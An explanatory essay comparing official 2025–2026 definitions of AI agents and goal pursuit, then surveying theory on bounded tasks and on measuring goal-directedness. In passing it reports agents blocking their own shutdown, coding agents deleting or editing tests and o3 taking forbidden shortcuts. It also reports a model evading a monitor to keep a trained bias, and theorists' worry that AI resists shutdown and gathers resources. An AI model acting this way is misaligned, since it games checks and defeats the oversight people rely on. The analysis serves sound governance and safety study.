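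Under the code, signatories should interpret ambiguous parts of the appendix in good faith, considering how probable and how severe the harm is. For "goal-pursuing", this puts the focus on persistence past a limit, such as an order to stop, a safeguard, or a rule that any competent employee would know without being told. The agent that blocks its own shutdown would count, whoever assigned its goal, and so would a coding agent that deletes the tests it cannot pass. The travel assistant would not count for looking for a coach after the railway cancels its train.

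Two developers could still interpret the word differently and both claim to follow the code. One might look for goals that nobody assigned, find none, and report that its model does not pursue goals. The other might measure persistence and report a lot of it in a very similar model. Their reports would differ mainly because of the developers' definitions, so an official could learn little about the models by comparing them.

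Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their practices in response. It would also help to know whether each agent took its instructions too far or pursued something else. Clearer limits might be enough in the first case, but they would do less about a goal that came from training. Uuk also describes an open letter, signed by campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, which objects that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify such declarations. Verifying declarations about goal pursuit would first require an agreed definition of the term.

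## What official guidance of 2025 and 2026 calls an AI agent

The EU's code of practice lists goal pursuit as a source of risk without defining it, whereas guidance on AI agents offers too many definitions. In *Agentic AI*, an analysis from the French data protection authority CNIL, Darous (2026) found no universally accepted definition and noted that an OECD report had identified about ten. None of the definitions below is legally binding. Most describe software that plans and acts with some independence, but they differ on whether an agent needs a goal and whether "agentic AI" requires more than one agent.

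### Definitions that mention a goal

The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) collects the features that existing definitions mention most often and maps them to the OECD's definition of an AI system. It therefore records how people use the terms, which may not match any real division between machines.

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of that paper, distinguishes "AI agent" from the related term "agentic AI". An AI agent perceives and affects its surroundings with some autonomy, uses tools where necessary "to achieve specific goals", and adjusts when its inputs or circumstances change. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that break down tasks and pursue complex objectives over extended periods with minimal human supervision. A coding agent that works alone all night is an AI agent but not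 agentic AI. If it hands the testing to a second agent, the pair might count as agentic AI even though the job is the same.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, written for federal departments, describes AI agents in nearly the same words. Its definition of agentic AI, however, covers "one or multiple coordinated AI agents", so a single coding agent qualifies. The guide also distinguishes agentic AI, which can attempt a task itself, from generative AI, which only produces content, such as a description of what somebody should do, when a user prompts it.

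Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, gives the most detailed account. The government launched its framework in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and June and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. It says there is no consensus on what an agent is, but that agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence "over multiple steps to achieve a user-defined goal". The phrase "user-defined" excludes any goal a model might have picked up in training.

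IMDA also separates an agent's *action-space*, which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its *autonomy*, which is the degree to which it can decide how to act towards a goal. A shop's agent that can pay refunds of any size but has to follow a fixed procedure for each one has a large action-space and little autonomy. A research agent that can investigate a question however it likes, but can only read files, has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy. This sense of autonomy is close to the Defense Science Board's, since both concern the choice of means to an end that someone else has set. But in IMDA's sense, autonomy also depends on the level of human involvement, so the research agent would have less of it if a person had to approve every search.

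### Definitions that leave the goal out

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says an agent must be able to receive and process input from its environment and use it to carry out actions that may affect that environment. Its only example of an action is a function call, in which a model sends an instruction to other software. The description does not mention goals, planning or duration. Read literally, it fits a spam filter that moves suspicious emails to a junk folder. The Commission adds that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose AI model, which most spam filters lack. It says "typically" because people use the term "agent" for many different things.

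In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US standards institute NIST describes an AI agent system as consisting of at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The word "discretionary" rules out the invoice sorter, where a language model may read the supplier's name but has no discretion over actions, because the program always moves the file next. NIST treats "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as other names for the same systems. Its request covers only the security of agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and excludes chatbots not set up to act autonomously. NIST mentions goals only as a hazard, when it refers to models that "pursue misaligned objectives".

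NIST's vocabulary has since changed, though its definition has not. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's project on security controls, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, now uses the term "SI agents", with separate guidance planned for single agents and for groups. NIST has not altered its earlier documents, and the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to *AI by any other name?* (Dickey). Some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, so foreign readers could easily mistake an "SI agent" for something more powerful than an AI agent.

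The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, writes that combining generative AI with tools and "new ways of interacting with the world" lets the AI automate "more open-ended tasks". In *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*, the law firm Slaughter and May draws a fuller definition from the regulator's report: a system that combines large language models with other tools and can probably handle several kinds of input, plan, reason, act and learn. The ICO's report is not formal guidance.

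China's Cyberspace Administration and two other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the guidelines define agents as intelligent systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". This definition mentions neither goals nor tasks. According to a translation published by the newsletter Sinocism, the guidelines later list task understanding, task planning and tool use among the technologies that China wants to improve.

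### The wordings side by side

The table shows what each body includes in its definition or in the passage that explains it. A dash means the element is missing.

| Source and term | Goal | Tools | Adaptation | Duration | Number of agents | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI agent" | Specific goals | As needed | To changing inputs and contexts | – | One implied | A degree of autonomy |
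| OECD, "agentic AI" | Complex objectives | – | – | Extended periods | Several | Minimal |
| Government of Canada, "agentic AI" | Goals | External tools | In its definition of agents | Extended periods | One or more | Limited |
| IMDA, "agent" | Set by the user | Yes | To new information | Multiple steps | One or more in a system | Varies |
| European Commission, "AI agent" | – | Function calls, as an example | – | – | Several for some uses of "agentic AI" | – |
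| NIST, "AI agent system" | Only as a risk | Required | – | – | One or more | Can be little or none |
| Slaughter and May on the ICO, "agentic AI" | – | Required | Learning | – | – | – |
| Xinhua on China, "AI agent" | – | – | – | – | – | "Autonomous" |

The French analysis has no row because it compares other bodies' definitions. Darous overstates their agreement when he concludes that they all include autonomy, interaction with an environment, and the ability to reason in order to achieve a goal. Neither the Commission wording nor the ICO wording he quotes includes a goal. In the ICO's, an agent "can carry out processes or tasks with varying levels of sophistication and autonomy". Like Darous, Inria (2026), the French computing research institute, found "a level of autonomy to achieve a goal" in all the definitions it examined, along with collaboration among several agents.

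Darous is more convincing about where an agent begins. He places the boundary at the ability to act and change the state of other systems, and cites Inria's view that "autonomy in action" matters more than access to information. By this test, an assistant that only looks up train times is not an agent, but one that buys the ticket is. An inspector could check this from a list of the assistant's permissions. However, the test considers only what a system can affect, so it would also count a program that buys the same ticket every Monday as an agent.

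### Goals and tasks in the guidance

Two public bodies distinguish goals from tasks. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) summarises guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. In that summary, agentic AI fulfils complex, overarching goals rather than isolated tasks, while AI agents are single systems that perform certain tasks. The government of New South Wales treats tasks as the means to a goal: an agent "identifies tasks to achieve a goal".

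The European supervisor distinguishes goals from tasks mainly by size. Organising a conference would be an overarching goal and booking the hall an isolated task. But booking the hall can involve a dozen emails, a refusal and a change of date, and a system that handles all of these is behaving in a goal-directed way, however small the job. The Australian version is better because it describes a relation between a task and a goal that an observer could look for. If a system works out for itself that it needs a hall, and stops looking for one when the conference moves online, the booking was a means to a further goal.

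The OECD similarly describes agentic AI as breaking down tasks while pursuing objectives, but never explains how a task differs from a goal. Canada and Singapore use the two words more or less interchangeably. The Canadian guide describes agentic AI as "carrying out tasks" and "pursuing defined goals" in one sentence, without indicating that these are different activities. Singapore's IMDA includes a goal in its definition, but elsewhere describes agents that complete tasks on behalf of humans. The ICO refers to tasks, and New Zealand's business ministry defines agentic AI as performing tasks for a user by designing its own workflow.

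The loose usage hides a useful distinction in Canada's own example, which grades an assistant for scheduling meetings:

- At level 1 it suggests times and a person sends the invitations.
- At level 2 it proposes a time and drafts an invitation for approval.
- At level 3 it receives an instruction such as "Schedule a meeting with Marc, Lisa, and Darren next week" and books the meeting itself.
- At level 4 it watches for changes in people's availability and proposes or makes new arrangements within set limits.

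The guide presents these as four degrees of autonomy. From level 1 to level 3, the person does progressively less of a job that ends when the invitations go out. Level 4 is a different kind of change, because the assistant now maintains an outcome (a meeting that everyone can attend) and finds another way to achieve it when something disrupts it. Level 4 could involve more supervision than level 3, if a person had to approve each new meeting time.

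The guide also warns of "misaligned task execution", in which a system optimises for the wrong objective or takes shortcuts even though its prompt seemed clear. Despite the name, this is a problem with goals. One of the guide's case studies shows how hard such a problem can be to recognise. A service agent meant to draft replies to the public starts closing cases during a busy period, so some people get incomplete service. The ticketing system automatically marks a case as resolved after certain replies, so the closures need not reflect any goal, though a manager might suspect that the agent had adopted the goal of clearing the queue. The recommended safeguard, a "draft only" mode that cannot change a case's status, works under either explanation.

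### Testing and buying "agentic" systems

Vague terms cause the most trouble when someone has to test or pay for a system. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* compares how leading technology firms and consultancies define agents, using seven features: autonomy, reliance on a language model, learning, memory, planning, collaboration and perception. Only autonomy appears in every definition, and the companies disagree about what it involves. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey suggests that anyone who has asked a chatbot for a sonnet has used a rudimentary agent.

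CSIS argues that this undermines testing because no standard set of tests can suit both a short script and a system that makes its own decisions. It also weakens procurement. If a defence ministry orders "agentic capabilities" without specifying what the system must do, one supplier can deliver a chatbot made to look like an agent and another a system with more autonomy than the ministry realised, and both will have met the contract. Legal reviewers then have trouble deciding whether to treat the product as decision support, an autonomous platform or something else.

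The proposed remedy is to classify each system by its place in an organisation. Buyers would record its role in decisions, what it may start without approval, whether it works with people or other agents, and who answers for its actions. They would also record how earlier design choices shape its output and which human routines it disrupts. Suppliers would fill in "agent capability sheets", and the answers would determine how each system is tested. A tool-using agent with access to critical systems would undergo realistic scenarios and deliberate attacks, while a program that only gives advice would need less testing.

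The cases CSIS gives are mostly hypothetical, but the procurement problem is plausible, and Scharre identified the same one in orders for "an autonomous vehicle". The remedy also makes the word "agent" nearly unnecessary, because an official would know, for example, that a program can order spare parts up to a certain value without approval. One weakness is that CSIS would classify systems "labeled agentic or deployed with agent-like features", so a supplier could avoid the label and then dispute whether its product has the features. Requiring the sheet for any software that can act without approval would be simpler.

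None of the recorded items concerns goals. CSIS, however, warns of a failure that does involve them, in which a system might execute a task perfectly without recognising that the local situation has changed and made the task a catastrophic mistake. The drone that keeps filming a ruined bridge fails in this way, and a capability sheet would reveal the risk only if someone had tested for it.

### A degree of autonomy or a change of structure

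Osmond and Jego think the official definitions fail for a technical reason. They compared eleven legal, policy and company texts with the documentation of six AI developers, and one recurring error they identify is the "levels of autonomy" fallacy. Regulators picture a scale from full human control to none, and place agents towards the end with none. In Osmond and Jego's view, a language model becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools and runs it in a loop, rather than when people reduce their control over it.

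Suppose a model drafts replies to customers and an employee sends them. If the company sends every draft automatically instead, human involvement falls, but the model still produces one text per email. If the company lets the model look up the order, check the stock, issue a refund and decide what to do next, the structure changes, and this could be true even if an employee still approves each refund.

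Osmond and Jego conclude from this that rules about a system's "reasoning" or "judgment" target something nobody can audit, whereas an inspector can read the standing instructions, tool permissions and loop code. They also criticize definitions that require several agents, because these leave out a single model with permission to change a live database. This second criticism seems right, and the Canadian and Singaporean wordings already avoid the problem.

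The structural argument is weaker when it treats differences of degree as an illusion. Systems with a loop still vary in how much supervision they receive, and a coding agent that asks before every edit poses less risk than the same agent with approvals switched off. Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition requires "minimal human intervention once objectives are set", which is a matter of degree. A loop is also weak evidence of goal-directedness, since the basic loop in a coding agent never checks whether the work is done.

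They also claim that standing instructions and tool permissions strictly limit an agent's behaviour. Permissions can do that, but instructions are less reliable. For example, o3 took forbidden shortcuts when given impossible puzzles.

Some of the criticism was already out of date when the paper appeared on 31 March 2026. The paper judges NIST by a general framework from 2023 and Singapore by one from 2020, although both had published texts specifically about agents in January 2026. NIST's text defines agents by their scaffolding and tools, which is close to what Osmond and Jego ask for. Singapore's current framework lists instructions, tools and access controls among an agent's components and also grades human involvement, so one document can evidently combine the two approaches.

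### The case for leaving the term undefined

The AI Act does not treat agents as a separate category, and the European Commission sees no need to define them in law. It considers the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model sufficient to cover them. The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people therefore apply to agents, as do the transparency rules for systems that interact with people. An agent with a high-risk purpose will have to meet the high-risk requirements when those take effect. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary.

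This approach has two advantages. A company cannot escape the rules by calling its agent an assistant, and nobody has to decide when a changing product becomes an agent. According to Darous, ChatGPT only generated text when OpenAI released it in November 2022. It gained web browsing in March 2023 and a standard way of connecting to outside applications in June 2025. If the law had a separate category for agents, someone would have had to decide which of these additions, or which later one, triggered new duties.

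Osmond and Jego object that the general rules fit agents badly. The Act relies on a system's intended purpose, but nobody can list in advance the steps an agent will take. It also divides duties between the provider and the organisation that uses the system, although a user who puts a freely available model in a loop and connects it to a customer database has created most of the risk. EU law partly addresses the second objection, since a customer who adapts a system for a high-risk use can become its provider. The first is harder to answer because, although a purpose such as recruitment is enough to classify an agent, the provider must still manage risks from actions it did not foresee.

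Data protection law has a similar difficulty. Organisations must have a specified purpose for using personal information, and the ICO warns that they may set purposes too broadly to allow for open-ended tasks. A purpose such as "handling my correspondence" could cover reading almost anything. The rule plainly applies to an agent with that purpose, but it does little to help the agent's maker decide which files the agent should be able to open. Darous takes the middle position that current European law already covers agents but authorities need to adapt how they apply it.

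Guidance can supply that help without a precise definition. The Canadian guide recommends logs that the agent cannot alter, an off switch outside the agent, and human confirmation before the agent spends money or publishes anything, unless the impact is low and the action is easy to reverse. These measures make sense for any program that can act, so a department loses little by applying them to a borderline case.

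A law can leave "agent" undefined only as long as no duty or exemption depends on the word. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems come close to making an exemption depend on it. Their paragraph on agentic systems is unclear, and under it a provider would need to know what "agentic" means before claiming the exemption for narrow tasks.

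## Bounded tasks in AI theory

AI theorists have thought more than lawmakers about what it would take to build a machine that only carries out tasks, mostly because they worried that future systems far more capable than people might pursue goals in ways nobody could stop. They looked for designs that would be useful without that risk.

### Tools and agents

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the group assumed an advanced AI would be an agent and neglected the option of building a tool. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore.

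Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, quotes Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. Both first calculate which action would give the highest value of some quantity. A tool then reports that action to the user, along with its likely results and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculating an action from carrying it out in nearly all modern software, and so could run even a very capable system as a tool. He saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its users, because it has no instructions to bring anything about.

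On this view, a route planner is a tool when it displays a route on a phone and part of an agent when it steers a driverless car, although the search is the same. The distinction depends on what happens to the output, so it does not show whether a system is organised around a goal. Producing an output and acting on it are easy to separate in a coding agent, because the model only generates a command and the surrounding software runs it. If a developer makes the software wait for approval before running each command, the agent is again close to being a tool.

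Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, replied that giving good advice is harder than it sounds. A very capable adviser has to work out what the user wants, predict the results of many actions, search for a good plan and explain it. Suppose it recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer. The user can't check this by reading the sequence. If programmers then score the explanations by how satisfied users are with them, the system is searching for ways to influence its users, and a false explanation may score well.

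Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software acts without waiting for a person's approval. A car adjusts its fuel mix by itself, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. In his view, Karnofsky had generalised from the small part of software that people see.

Branwen goes further, arguing that competition pushes tools to become agents. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the slower steps take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed, so a firm with good software gains a lot by removing the person. The person may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, the human players at first improved on the programs' choices. By around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking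 on the wrong square. The Ministry of Defence uses similar reasoning to argue against constant supervision of ships' defences.

Branwen's second argument is that acting helps a system learn. A coding model that can run tests gets direct feedback on whether its fix worked, while one that only suggests fixes needs a person to provide that feedback. An agent can also choose not to act, so in principle the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. Branwen acknowledges that this assumes the agent has learned when acting doesn't help. The argument also covers only performance, not the harm a wrong action can do, which is the reason airliners still have pilots. But the prediction was right for programming, where assistants that once suggested a few lines of code now edit files and run commands.

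### A goal with limits

If tools tend to become agents, designers could instead let a system act but limit what it is trying to achieve. The *Task-directed AGI* page on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI safety, develops this idea for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It describes a system that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. The opposite is a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world by itself.

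A task AI may still work unsupervised while it carries out an order. A reader's comment on Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* calls the term "task AI" confusing because it first makes people think of a system without autonomy. The page defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible within a limited region and time, and "with a limited amount of effort". "Make as many paperclips as possible" is a goal but not a task, because more effort always produces more paperclips.

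It is surprisingly hard to write a goal that meets this definition. Arbital's example comes from the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. Suppose Mickey wants the cauldron at least 90% full by 1 pm, and the broomstick chooses its actions with a utility function, a numerical score for each outcome:

*utility = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise*

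The broomstick keeps pouring even though its task seems bounded, with one cauldron, one deadline and no outcome that scores more than 1. It can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, because its camera might be faulty. It therefore picks the plan with the highest expected utility, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. Suppose it is 99% sure, and each further bucket halves the remaining doubt. One more bucket raises the probability to 99.5% and the next to 99.75%. The probability never reaches 100%, so another bucket is always slightly better.

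Arbital's remedy is to have the broomstick accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, so it can stop at 99%. The rule still permits a plan that floods the workshop, since that plan also fills the cauldron. It also permits any amount of destruction after 1 pm, because nothing that happens later affects the score. Arbital adds that every process inside the system would need similar limits. A process that optimized memory use without one could run indefinitely, even after the broomstick had put down its bucket.

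Another remedy is an objective that penalizes the system's use of resources and its unintended effects, as Drexler (2019) recommends in *Reframing Superintelligence*. If each bucket lowers utility by 0.001, a broomstick that is 99% sure the cauldron is full will pour three more, which add 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.00125 to expected utility before the penalty. It will then stop, because a fourth would add only about 0.0006.

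It is much harder to put a value on side effects than on a full bucket. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines an order to paint all cars pink, which a system should carry out without going on to fill the universe with pink cars. Researchers hope that "change as little as possible" will be easier to specify than everything people value. But a designer has to say what the change is measured against, and the obvious choice is a world in which the system did nothing. In a standard example, a system using this baseline cures cancer and then kills other people to keep the death rate where it would have been. The designer therefore also has to specify which consequences are part of the task, which brings back some of the questions about human values that the approach was meant to avoid.

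Working from separate orders lets a system ask its user about an ambiguous order and lets its designers limit its power to what the order requires. In a discussion on Arbital, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that asking people about every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical. He preferred a system that predicts what a person would tell it to do and only occasionally checks. Yudkowsky thought it would be much easier to build a machine that makes a burrito with few side effects than one that predicts human judgements so well.

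Christiano's objection is strong and resembles Branwen's point about the slow human in the trading firm. However, his alternative gives up part of what made the tasks bounded. Each order still ends, but the system then supplies the next one itself, so the work as a whole may never finish.

### Many services in place of one agent

The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that anyone needs a single general agent. He proposes a large collection of AI services that each do a bounded task, including some that develop new services. Together they could do whatever a general agent could.

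Drexler's main example is a translation service, which takes in a text and returns a translation. It might translate better if it knew a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, but it has no goal beyond the text in front of it. Many theorists expect advanced AI to gather resources and protect itself from shutdown, because these steps help with almost any goal. Drexler replies that they help only with goals that extend into the future. A service that finishes translating in two seconds would waste effort by acquiring money, however intelligent it was.

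Drexler argues that if developers count computing power as a cost, training will remove abilities that a service doesn't need. Since 2019, developers have mostly built more general systems instead, and the same language model now translates, writes programs and plans holidays. Ngo (2019) anticipated this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, arguing that it would be more efficient to unify services that need similar abilities. Drexler's basic point still holds, since a general model can do a narrow job and stop, but the model is then limited by its assignment rather than by a lack of other abilities.

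Drexler argues that a collection of bounded services need not behave like an agent, even if every service in it maximises a utility function. One service might propose designs for a bridge while another looks for faults in them. Their utility functions conflict, there is no standard way to combine them, and a user can consult either service without the other. This is a good reason not to assume that the collection must be an agent, but it doesn't rule out the possibility. Drexler accepts that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents" and calls for research into how agent-like behaviour could emerge from linked services. He compares such behaviour to that of an economy, which tends to accumulate resources and improve its technology although nobody directs it to.

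An online shop could drift in this way. Suppose one program advertises yesterday's most-clicked product, a second reorders whatever has sold out, and a third gives the most space on the website to the products with the most stock. Each finishes its job every night. Over some months the shop fills up with impulse buys, and if a supplier withdraws one, the programs soon replace it with another. The shop as a whole tends towards impulse sales, although none of its programs measures them. The European Commission's draft rule on linked systems, which limits the exemption for a "narrow procedural task", addresses a similar problem by taking into account what the parts do together.

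Ngo worries more about a service that combines the others. It would need a broad understanding of the world to handle new assignments, and it would have to run for long periods to carry out complicated plans. If it were goal-directed, it could use all the bounded services to reach its goal. Commercial pressure might produce a similar system. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's recommended strategy or another's execution of it, her company has little reason to keep her and might give the combined system a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

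Ngo summarizes his objection as a dilemma in which more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. He still thinks a very capable collection of services would be much less likely than a very capable agent to cause a catastrophe.

### Four tests for a bounded task

The work of Arbital and Drexler suggests four tests for whether an assignment is bounded:

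- It has a stopping point, after which further work counts for nothing.
- It limits the resources the system may use, such as time, money and computing power.
- It limits side effects.
- It gives the system no interest in what happens after completion.

Translating a letter meets all four criteria in Drexler's account, as long as developers penalize computation, while making as many paperclips as possible meets none of them.

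The last two tests can conflict. A system that gives no weight to what happens after its task ends has no reason to resist being switched off at that point. But it also has no reason to avoid damage that appears later, as with the broomstick after 1 pm. A limit on side effects therefore has to include delayed ones.

The coding agent's instruction, "Make the failing tests pass", does best on the first test. The agent can run the tests and see the result, which is better evidence than the broomstick gets from its camera. But some tests pass on one run and fail on the next, for instance because they depend on a slow network. The instruction doesn't specify how many passes are enough, so a very cautious agent could keep checking, much as the broomstick keeps pouring. It also doesn't specify when to give up, so if the tests are impossible to pass honestly, the agent has no legitimate way to finish.

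The instruction sets no limit on resources or side effects. An agent could spend ten minutes on the bug or all night, and with access to the company's cloud account, it could rent more computers to try a hundred repairs at once. It might also edit the tests, or upgrade a shared software library and break a colleague's program. Read literally, the instruction even allows the agent to break tests that already pass.

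The instruction does better on the last criterion because it asks for nothing after the tests pass. An agent told to "keep the tests passing" would have a reason to watch its colleagues' later changes and undo any that broke a test, and perhaps to avoid being switched off. But the original instruction doesn't require the agent to clean up, so the agent could leave a program running that slows the company's servers for weeks.

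A developer could supply most of the missing limits in a few lines. She could name the tests and require five passes in a row, allow one hour and no paid services, restrict changes to one folder outside the tests, and tell the agent to shut down anything it started. She could also tell it to stop and explain if it can't succeed. Written limits may not be enough, since o3 sometimes took shortcuts despite such an instruction. It is safer to also enforce them outside the model by making the test files read-only, cutting off the agent after an hour, and running it on a temporary copy of the project.

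However, all four tests apply to the assignment, and an agent may not pursue exactly what its assignment describes. Arbital's warning about open-ended processes inside a system also applies here. If training had given a coding agent a tendency to pass tests by any means, a bounded instruction would not remove it. The developer would have to study the agent's behaviour to find such a tendency, and formal measures of goal-directedness are meant for this.

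## Inferring a goal from how well it predicts behaviour

One way to infer an agent's goal, whatever task it was assigned, is to assume it has a certain goal and check how well that assumption predicts its actions. This doesn't require finding the goal written down inside the machine. If assuming that a coding agent wants the tests to pass predicts most of what it does, then on this view the agent has that goal to that extent.

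### The intentional stance

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer uses the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. From the *design stance*, the observer assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its surroundings, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

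The intentional stance can make a chess program's moves easier to predict. Hardly anyone could predict its next move from its circuits, but someone who assumes that it wants to win can usually ignore most of the legal moves and consider only the half-dozen or so that have some merit. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs and desires in the full sense, because having them consists only in being predictable in this way.

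An obvious objection is that the strategy also works on thermostats. Dennett raised a harder case, the lectern in his lecture room. If an observer supposed that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, they would correctly predict that it stays put. Dennett rules out the lectern because everyone already knew it would do nothing, so the supposed desire adds no predictive power. He accepts the thermostat, but only as a very poor case. Its "belief" is hardly about heat, since the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers enabled it to see people shivering and buy its own fuel, it would suit fewer other jobs, and "it wants the room warm" would describe it much more specifically.

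Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter rule that excludes thermostats. Under his "unity condition", we can attribute a goal only if it unites episodes that otherwise have little in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus and one movement cover every case, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. An animal that gets food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, satisfies the condition. A coding agent probably does too, because reading a file, rerunning a test and editing a line have little in common except that they help to fix the program. Bennett treats the condition as a matter of degree.

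Another objection is that goals would then depend on the observer. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict people entirely by physics and so would have no need to attribute beliefs to anyone. Dennett replied that these Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with many different finger movements and words, and the market reacts in much the same way to all of them. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behaviour is an objective fact. Formal measures are attempts to quantify that predictive success.

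### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of the same behaviour. A *device* explanation maps inputs directly to outputs, as in "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An *agent* explanation combines a goal with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. For a thermostat, the two are about equally simple ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting"), so the paper places it "on the knife edge". One of AlphaGo's neural networks can play well by only reacting to the board, without searching ahead, but describing it as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the agent explanation, "it wants to win at Go", is short.

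The method uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities in the light of evidence. The observer gives each type of explanation a probability of one half at the start. Each type is a weighted mixture of many specific explanations, such as different rules for devices and different goals for agents. The observer then calculates how probable the observed behaviour is under each mixture:

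*probability that the system is an agent = A ÷ (A + D)*

Here A is the probability of the behaviour under the agent mixture, and D is the probability under the device mixture. Suppose a system makes ten moves, each with a probability of 0.9 under the agent mixture and 0.5 under the device mixture. A is then 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, and D is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.001, so the probability that the system is an agent is about 99.7%.

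Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. The possible devices reacted only to the square in front of them and their last move, which still allows more than 100 trillion rules.

| Path of the triangle | Favoured explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
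| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The third result makes sense because the blue balloon is hard to reach, so even a clumsy route there is unlikely to be an accident. The last result is less informative because the method allows only two explanations, and random movement fits both badly. "Device" may therefore mean only that no goal on the list predicts the behaviour well.

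The result therefore depends heavily on the list of goals. When the triangle turned at every wall, the method favoured a device. Orseau and colleagues accept that an observer might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls, but they think this explanation is less appealing when such a simple rule is available. They may be right, but their experiment could not have shown otherwise, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It looked like an agent only when the researchers allowed for changes of goal.

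With language models, the two explanations can be very hard to tell apart. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have been planning to get information past the monitor, or it might have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues thought the habit more likely because the training was so narrow, but they wanted further investigation. If both explanations make the observed summaries equally likely, then by Bayes' rule the summaries don't change the odds between them.

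### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A regulator will often want to know how strongly a system's behaviour points to one particular goal, such as passing tests. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for this called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Entropy here is a measure of randomness. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The calculation has four steps:

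1. Describe what the system observes, what it can do and what follows. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can tell which side it is on before moving.
2. Write the candidate goal as a utility function. Here, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.
3. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the most random decision rule that achieves it. The resulting set covers every level of competence, and choosing the most random rule avoids extra assumptions about how the mouse behaves.
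4. Take the rule in this set that best predicts what the mouse actually does, and calculate how much better it predicts than a random guess.

In symbols:

*MEG = maximum over m of E[ Σ ( ln m(a | o) − ln(1/n) ) ]*

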